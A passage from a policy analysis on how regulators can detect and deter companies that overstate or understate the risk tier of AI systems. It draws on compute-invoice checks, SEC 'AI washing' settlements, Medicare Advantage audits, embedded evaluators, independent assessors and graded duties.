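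The estimates were within 1% of the true figure on networks of about 300 artificial neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation. But the method assumes that some of the system's scores follow a normal distribution, which isn't always true, and it measures only ordinary malfunctions, not deliberate attacks. It would also do little to check tiers under the AI Act. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act however rarely it fails, so a low failure rate would not prove that its provider had overstated the risk.

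### Checking a compute figure

A regulator can compare a developer's reported training compute with its cloud invoices or with the running time of its own chips. Suppose a developer tells the Commission that its model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold, but its invoices show only one million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. In the low-precision arithmetic that some developers use for training, an H100 can do at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. One million hours is 3.6 billion seconds, so the chips could have done at most about 7 × 10^24 operations. The reported figure is impossible unless the developer also used other chips, in which case it would have to produce the invoices for those chips.

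A developer that reports too little is harder to catch. Suppose the invoices show 20 million hours and the developer reports 9 × 10^24 operations. If the chips ran at 30% of their top speed in a more precise format, they performed about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. But the developer could say that more than half of those went to failed experiments and serving customers, neither of which counts toward the threshold. The regulator would need logs showing what each job was for. A developer could also leave out the invoices from a second cloud company.

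Invoices are therefore better at exposing exaggeration, because they show the most a developer could have done. The Commission can request information from the model's provider, so it would normally have to get these records from the company it is checking. It could make falsification riskier by asking the cloud company to confirm them voluntarily. Statistical searches for bunching don't need company records, but they can only suggest that some developers responded to a threshold, without identifying which.

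### Different stories for different audiences

A company may describe the same product differently depending on what it wants from each audience. It might tell an authority that its software only files CVs, but tell employers in a sales brochure that it "finds your best candidates". Since advertising helps define a system's intended purpose, the brochure alone could put the software in the high-risk tier.

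The same comparison can also reveal exaggeration. A developer might tell officials that its model is dangerous enough for a restricted programme, but tell investors that it expects no unusual safety costs. Some differences are innocent, since lawyers, engineers and salespeople emphasise different things. A contradiction about a specific fact, such as whether the product ranks people, is better evidence than a difference in tone.

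Financial regulators already punish companies for "AI washing", which means exaggerating their use of AI to investors and clients. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about how they used AI. The firms paid a combined $400,000 and neither admitted nor denied the charges, according to Reuters' *US SEC fines two investment advisers over AI claims* (2024).

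Delphia's share was $225,000. PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for 'AI Washing' Marketing Violations* reports that its misleading statements ran from August 2019 to August 2023. That comes to about $56,000 a year, which a company might easily recover from a few new clients. The SEC has also penalized individuals. In another 2024 case, described by the law firm Seward & Kissel (2024), a chief executive had to pay more than $460,000 and accept a five-year ban from the securities industry, and a board member paid $60,000. A personal ban may deter managers more than a fine that the company pays.

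These cases show that a regulator can act against exaggeration, but not how often it succeeds, because nobody knows how many firms made similar claims without the SEC noticing. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) attributes AI washing to competitive pressure, which would affect many more companies than the few that have settled.

The SEC's task was also easier in that it involved a question of fact. A firm's own computers show whether it fed its clients' data into an algorithm, whereas a company that calls its CV search high-risk can defend the label as a matter of interpretation.

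### What Medicare's audits recover

Medicare has much more experience checking for overstatement. When it audits private insurers, it samples members of a plan, asks the insurer for their medical records and checks whether the records support each diagnosis that raised a payment. The insurer has to repay the extra money it received for an unsupported diagnosis, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

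The 37 audits that recovered $13.7 million covered 201 members per contract, or about 7,400 in total. The agency therefore recovered roughly $1,850 per member checked, which suggests that the auditors were finding real errors. In May 2025 it reported that its audits of payments for 2011 to 2013 had found overpayments of 5% to 8%.

The audits were a weak deterrent because they reached so few members. The agency audited about 5% of contracts a year, and a sample of 201 members is only 0.4% of a contract with 50,000. If the insurer repays only what it wrongly received for the sampled members, it can expect to return 0.02% of its total overpayment, or 20 cents for every $1,000.

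If the agency instead applied the sample's error rate to the whole contract, the expected repayment would rise to $50 per $1,000 with no additional audits. The agency adopted a rule in 2023 to do this for payments from 2018 onwards, but a federal court in Texas set the rule aside in September 2025. The agency had also announced that it would audit all eligible contracts each year, increasing the number audited from about 60 to about 550.

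Better sampling would still not catch insurers that report real diseases only for the money, because the medical records support the diagnoses. Audits of AI filings would have a similar weakness, since the provider writes the documents the auditor reads. A company that wanted its CV database in the high-risk tier could describe a matching function in the manual, and might build a crude one.

### When most flags are wrong

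Even an accurate check produces many false alarms if few providers over-claim. Suppose providers declare 1,000 systems high-risk, and 50 of these declarations are over-claims. A check that catches 80% of the over-claims and wrongly flags 10% of the other declarations would flag 40 over-claims and 95 correct declarations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
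| Truly high-risk | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags (about 30%) are correct. The check is still useful, because an inspector who opened files at random would find an over-claim in only 5% of them. But an authority that treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse more than two honest providers for each false claim it found.

Catching more of the over-claims would hardly help. If the check found all 50, about 34% of its flags would be right. If it still found only 40 but wrongly flagged just 2% of the truly high-risk systems, the share would rise to 68%. An authority choosing between two checks should first compare how often each one wrongly flags honest companies.

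The regulator could also have a second reviewer check the 135 flagged systems. If that reviewer were as accurate as the first, about 32 over-claims and 9 or 10 honest filings would still be flagged, so roughly 77% of the final flags would be right. However, 18 of the 50 over-claims would now go undetected. These figures also assume that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if the same unclear guideline confuses both.

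A regulator can also start with the kinds of filings where over-claims are more common. If 20 of 100 high-risk filings for searchable CV databases were over-claims, the original check would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag 8 of the other 80, so two-thirds of its flags would be right. But borderline products are also the hardest to judge, so the check could wrongly flag well over 10% of honest providers.

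A false alarm about overstated risk can harm the people a system affects. The 95 wrongly flagged systems in the table are high-risk, and if the authority persuaded their providers to drop the label, job applicants or borrowers would lose the protection that goes with it. A false alarm about understated risk would normally only burden a company with unnecessary duties. It would therefore be sensible for an authority to treat a flag for exaggeration as a reason to ask questions, and to move a system to a lower tier only after a full review.

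### Proving intent

To prove an error, an authority needs to know what the system does and what the rule requires. Proving intent also requires evidence of what people at the company believed and why they chose the label. If 10 of the 50 over-claims were deliberate and the rest came from caution or confusion, the check would catch about eight of the ten, so only 6% of its 135 flags would be deliberate over-claims.

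Several of the Act's rules on fines take intent into account. An authority can fine a provider for the misclassification itself only if the provider did it to escape the high-risk duties. For most other fines, authorities must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent and what the company gained from it. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model only if it finds that the provider was at least negligent.

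Internal documents are the best evidence. If an engineer's memo concludes that the CV database is plainly exempt, and a manager replies that the company needs the CE mark for a tender next month, the company would find it hard to explain the higher classification as caution. Such records may be difficult to get, since advice from outside lawyers is often confidential and few people write down that they intend to mislead a regulator.

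Whistleblowers can supply some of the missing information because they may have been present when the company chose its classification. The AI Office now has a confidential reporting tool for them, as well as separate tools for complaints from the public and for companies that build on someone else's model. EU law protects people who report breaches of the Act from retaliation. But employees are probably more willing to risk retaliation to report a hidden danger than to report an unnecessary label, which seems to hurt nobody. The law may also not protect someone who reports an exaggeration that broke no rule.

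Without evidence from inside a company, an authority can look for behaviour that caution would not explain. Suppose a company sells the same database under two names, and files as high-risk only the version it markets to large employers, who like the CE mark. A company worried about fines would have filed both as high-risk. It is also suspicious if a provider changes its classification just before a subsidy deadline and changes it back afterwards. Each of these may have an innocent explanation, so they are most convincing in combination.

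A regulator can also learn from how a company reacts to correction. A company that chose the higher tier because it was unsure should be relieved when an authority tells it in writing that its tool is exempt. If a company fights to keep the higher classification, it presumably benefits from it, although it might simply not want to waste the money it has spent on compliance.

Regulators can sometimes correct a false classification without proving intent, which they need to do mainly when they want to punish someone. Medicare recovers money for an unsupported diagnosis without asking why the insurer reported it. Similarly, a European authority can order a misclassified system into the high-risk tier without asking why the provider misclassified it.

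### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators gained much closer access to two leading developers in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

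OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An embedded evaluator could help detect errors in either direction. An outside tester sees only how a model performs during the test, while an embedded evaluator might see earlier results, learn which tests the company chose not to publish and ask the engineers what they think. If a developer put a model in its top risk level against the judgement of its own testers, an embedded evaluator would be among the few outsiders who could notice.

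The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. Bank examiners work for the state and have legal powers, whereas METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation and can't impose a fine or change a model's tier. An evaluator that hopes to keep its access also has some reason to avoid a damaging dispute. METR's influence comes mainly from publication, which is where redactions matter most. A company could have a legitimate reason to remove the details of a hacking test, but readers may need those details to judge whether the risk was exaggerated.

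The arrangements are also small. Six people cannot review every decision at a company that releases several models a year, and Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. Neither company presented the programme as a check on whether it had chosen the right tier. The makers of hiring tools, who will file most of Europe's high-risk systems, have no comparable programme.

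The Commission could get similar access without an invitation by appointing independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model. Those experts would have legal authority, but they would come for a particular evaluation and see only what they thought to ask for. An embedded evaluator is more likely to find something that nobody outside the company knew to look for.

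## How can rules make accurate classification the best choice?

Catching false claims is slow and uncertain, so a rule works better if companies have little to gain by making them. In the payoff model, a company gains from over-claiming when B − C − qP is above zero. Better detection raises only the chance of being caught (q). Legislators can also change the benefit of the tier (B), the cost of its duties (C) and the penalty for a false claim (P). However, lowering the benefit or raising the cost discourages over-claiming but encourages under-claiming.

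### Rewarding safeguards instead of risk

A legislator could abolish the benefit, which would discourage over-claiming but encourage under-claiming. The well-prepared company with the CV database, which gained 150,000 euros by over-claiming in the earlier example, would then lose 100,000. But a company with a truly high-risk system whose duties cost 250,000 would gain 200,000 by under-claiming, where it used to lose 50,000.

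It is usually better to keep the benefit and give it to any company that adopts the safeguards, whatever its tier. The company with the CV database could then meet the high-risk requirements voluntarily and gain 200,000 euros, more than it would get from a false claim. The high-risk company would still lose 250,000 euros if it hid its tier and dropped the safeguards, so it would have no new reason to claim a lower tier.

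The EU did roughly this when Article 4a extended permission to process sensitive data to every tier on the same conditions. South Korea has done it only in part, because public bodies there give priority to assessed products only if they are in the high-impact tier. If assessed products outside the tier also got priority, a supplier with a borderline product would have no reason to claim that it is high-impact.

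Medicare is making a similar change by asking for evidence of care behind a diagnosis. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) says that from 2027 the agency will ignore diagnoses that an insurer adds after reviewing a patient's records, unless the insurer can link them to an actual visit. Most commenters opposed the plan unless it included exceptions. They argued that technical problems sometimes prevent insurers from linking a valid diagnosis to a visit, and that small and regional insurers would suffer most. CMS made an exception for patients who switch insurers. Another commenter predicted that insurers would find visits to link the diagnoses to, in which case the rule would improve paperwork without changing payments. Rewarding AI safeguards carries the same risk, so someone has to check that the safeguards exist.

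Some benefits, such as early access to a model that finds software flaws, can't be separated from danger in this way, so it matters more who does the classifying.

### An assessor with nothing to gain

If an outside assessor decides the tier before a company receives any benefit, a false claim succeeds only when the assessor makes a mistake. An assessor that wrongly accepted 10% of false claims would cut the CV company's gain, before any penalty, from 200,000 euros to an expected 20,000. A fee of 30,000 euros would then be enough to deter it. Honest companies would pay the fee too, which comes to 30 million euros for 1,000 systems.

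In the United States, the NSA, rather than the developer, already decides which models are covered frontier models. But the NSA also has an interest in the outcome. Its deputy director said the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), and designating a model leads the government to ask for access to it. The government also buys AI, and Lawfare points out that a "voluntary" framework looks different to a developer that sells to the federal government.

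In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan Liu to change this arrangement. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the expertise and the access to catch errors. The proposal has two parts:

1. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.
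2. The standards agency NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on what each organisation does.

The research centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The centres are less independent of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that each centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which already has contracts with the centres Liu names. A centre would have little reason to help a developer exaggerate, but it might hesitate to contradict the NSA.

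Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff. That answers the objection about cost better than the one about time. The assessment would come before the government's 30 days of access, since it determines whether the government asks for access. At $3 million per day of delay, an extra ten days would cost the developer in the earlier example $30 million. The developer could avoid some of that loss by submitting the model before training ended, but the assessors might then test a weaker model than the one it released.

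Secrecy is harder to deal with. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that when the government evaluates drugs, vehicles or building projects, it uses some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually review. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit in September and criticism that agencies had disclosed very little about how they test models. Liu's proposal would not make the hacking test public. One reason to keep it secret is that a published threshold would show developers exactly what score to aim for or avoid. But the public would then have to trust two organisations instead of one. The Congressional Research Service also warns that sensitive details about models could make federal systems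 a target for attackers, and each additional assessor is another place to steal those details from.

The published criteria for partners look more clearly worthwhile. If the criterion were whether a company operates grid equipment, one that only sells billing software to two utilities would find it harder to present itself as essential to the power grid. Competitors and journalists could also check the claim, which would raise q at almost no public cost.

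The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) recommends a federal body that would accredit private auditors, fund them from industry fees and assign them to developers. Developers could no longer pick an auditor known for giving companies the results they want. But paying the fees would be voluntary, so companies with something to hide might stay out.

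### Fines for overstatement

The EU's rules for high-risk systems punish deliberate understatement of risk but barely address overstatement. Treating the two equally would raise P for overstatement. The US government already pursues overstatement in health insurance, using the False Claims Act, a law against knowingly false claims for public money, against insurers it accuses of exaggerating patients' illnesses. The law firm Proskauer says these efforts are accelerating.

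In January 2026 the health system Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay a record $556 million over allegations that it had added about half a million diagnoses to patients' charts between 2009 and 2018. According to KFF Health News, the added diagnoses brought in about $1 billion in improper payments. Kaiser did not admit wrongdoing. If the allegations were true, it agreed to pay back about 56 cents for each dollar it gained, so even a company certain to get caught could have profited, before counting legal costs and damage to its reputation.

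The strongest objection to fining overstatement is that it could deter honest caution. The recruitment company with a 15% chance that its tool was high-risk filed high because compliance cost 400,000 euros, less than the expected fine of 450,000 for claiming the exemption. A fine of 300,000 for overstating the risk, with the same 20% chance of detection, would reverse that decision, even though it is only a fiftieth of the 15 million fine for understatement. There is an 85% chance that the tool is exempt, so filing high would carry an expected fine of 51,000 and cost 451,000 in total. If the tool did turn out to be high-risk, job applicants would have lost their protection because the company feared being fined for overstatement.

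One answer is to fine only companies that knew their claim was false. This protects the recruitment company, but the authority would then have to prove intent.

A safe harbour would put that burden on the company. The company would avoid the fine if, before filing, it had written down which facts made the tier uncertain and why it chose the higher one. It would also have to move to the lower tier once an authority told it in writing that the tool was exempt. No AI law seems to offer such a safe harbour for overstated risk, probably because hardly any punishes overstatement. In the nearest example, which was voluntary, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, published what it had been unable to rule out, and said it might relax the protections later.

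A company can honestly document its doubt and still file high because of the benefit. The company whose lawyers saw a 10% chance that its tool was high-risk could do this, even though it would have claimed the exemption if the label had been worth nothing. A stricter safe harbour could withhold the benefits until an authority confirmed the tier. Until then, the company would have to follow the high-risk duties but could not advertise the label or use it to win a contract. With B at zero, compliance would cost it 400,000 euros, against an expected fine of 300,000 for claiming the exemption, so it would not file high, though the recruitment company with the 15% chance still would.

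This would work less well for small companies without lawyers, which are often the least certain about their tier and the least able to write a convincing record of their reasons for choosing it. A short official form might help them, but it would also make dishonest answers easier to give.

### Medicare's across-the-board cut

Medicare also corrects for overstatement without identifying who is responsible. By law, it must lower all private plans' risk scores by at least 5.9%, and MedPAC notes that CMS has never used its power to cut them further. In the payoff model, this reduces B for everyone.

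The table shows the effect on three imaginary insurers with equally healthy members. Each insurer would earn $12,000 a year from its members if it recorded their illnesses just as traditional Medicare does.

| How the insurer records illness | Yearly payment before the cut | Yearly payment after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| As traditional Medicare does | $12,000 | $11,292 |
| Scores 10% higher | $13,200 | $12,421 |
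| Scores 20% higher | $14,400 | $13,550 |

The first insurer loses $708 per member although it did nothing wrong, and the third still receives $1,550 too much. The cut does little to discourage overstatement, because a diagnosis that used to add $3,400 still adds about $3,200. It may also encourage some overstatement, since the first insurer could restore its payment by raising its scores 6.3%.

Several groups asked CMS to vary the cut for 2027, with the lowest rate for insurers that record the fewest diagnoses. They argued that a uniform rate benefits large insurers at the expense of small ones. CMS kept the rate at 5.9% for all insurers, saying its analysis had found this sufficient. A varied cut would also have problems, because an insurer with unusually sick members can look the same as one that exaggerates.

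Even the right average is in dispute. In a memo titled *MedPAC*, written for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) uses CMS staff's lower estimate to argue that MedPAC overstates the problem. Since 2016, MedPAC has recommended that Medicare first stop counting diagnoses from health risk assessments, which are among the easiest to exaggerate, and use an across-the-board cut only for what remains. That order makes sense because a smaller remaining gap means a smaller cut for insurers that report accurately.

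Audits are the more precise alternative. In November 2026 CMS proposed audit changes that it estimates could recover about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). That is well below MedPAC's figure of $22 billion for 2026, but MedPAC's figure also includes payments for real diseases, which audits don't recover.

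An across-the-board correction suits AI poorly. A regulator can reduce a numerical score by 5.9%, but not a hiring tool's classification as high-risk. An AI regulator also has no equivalent of traditional Medicare to use in calculating the size of the correction. More importantly, when Medicare gets the cut wrong, insurers lose money, but an AI regulator that discounted every claim of danger would also discount the true ones. The method might work for a cash subsidy, where a government that suspected exaggeration could pay everyone less, though honest applicants would still lose out.

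### Gradual duties

A sharp cutoff creates a large reward for a small change. Medicare, for example, sorts counties into four groups by spending and caps its payments to private plans at 95%, 100%, 107.5% or 115% of each county's average spending, with the highest percentage for the counties that spend the least. If the cutoff between the 100% and 107.5% groups were just under $1,000 a month, a county that spent $1,000 would have a cap of $1,000, and one that spent $999 would have a cap of about $1,074. MedPAC calls these "cliff" effects and wants to replace the groups with a blend of local and national spending. Medicare already reduces the change for a county that switches groups by using the average of the two percentages.

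The same idea could apply to compute thresholds. Suppose the duties above 10^25 operations cost a developer 4 million euros, and training a slightly smaller model would lose it 2 million in sales. The developer would be 2 million better off with the smaller model. If the duties instead began at 1 million and rose in four steps as compute increased, shrinking the model to avoid the first step would save 1 million in duties but still lose 2 million in sales. In the payoff model, both C and B change less at each threshold, so a developer gains less from a small adjustment or a small lie.

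But gradual rules don't remove the incentive for a large lie, and they can make exaggeration easier. The incentive to exaggerate depends on whether each step costs about as much as it brings in. Under Medicare's risk scores, an additional diagnosis costs an insurer very little.

Adding more steps would also make classification harder. Practitioners already struggled with the AI Act's categories when they had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, and a third or fourth risk level for hiring tools would give them more chances to make mistakes. Some duties, such as setting up a quality management system, are also hard to divide into steps. Gradual duties therefore seem more promising for compute, which is a number, than for uses such as hiring, where officials would have to invent the steps.

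### Which error to tolerate

No combination of these remedies will eliminate both understatement and overstatement of risk, so a regulator has to decide how much of each to accept. When a company understates the risk of a hiring tool, it mainly harms job applicants, who didn't choose the tool and may never learn that it rejected them. Competitors that obeyed the rules also lose business. A company that overstates the risk bears most of the burden itself, and applicants may get protection that the law didn't require.

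The regulator can compare the harm from unnecessary duties with the harm from missing safeguards. Suppose unnecessary duties waste 400,000 euros, while leaving a high-risk tool without safeguards does 3.6 million euros more harm than the safeguards would have cost. The higher tier is then the better choice when a tool has more than a 10% chance of being high-risk, even though most tools near that threshold will not be high-risk. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh model an institution that sets a standard in a similar way, by weighing its gain from each qualified applicant it accepts against its loss from each unqualified one.

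For hiring tools, a regulator can reasonably tolerate more overstatement than understatement. Overstatement is harder to tolerate where companies in the higher tier receive public money, because taxpayers bear most of the cost of a false claim. It is also harder to tolerate where a false claim gets someone early access to a model that can break into computer networks.

Tolerating over-claims also does more harm as they accumulate. If a team can inspect 100 files a year and 50 of the 1,000 systems in the high-risk database don't belong there, it wastes about five inspections. If another 1,000 needless filings were added, it would waste more than half its inspections, and some dangerous tools it would otherwise have caught would stay in use.
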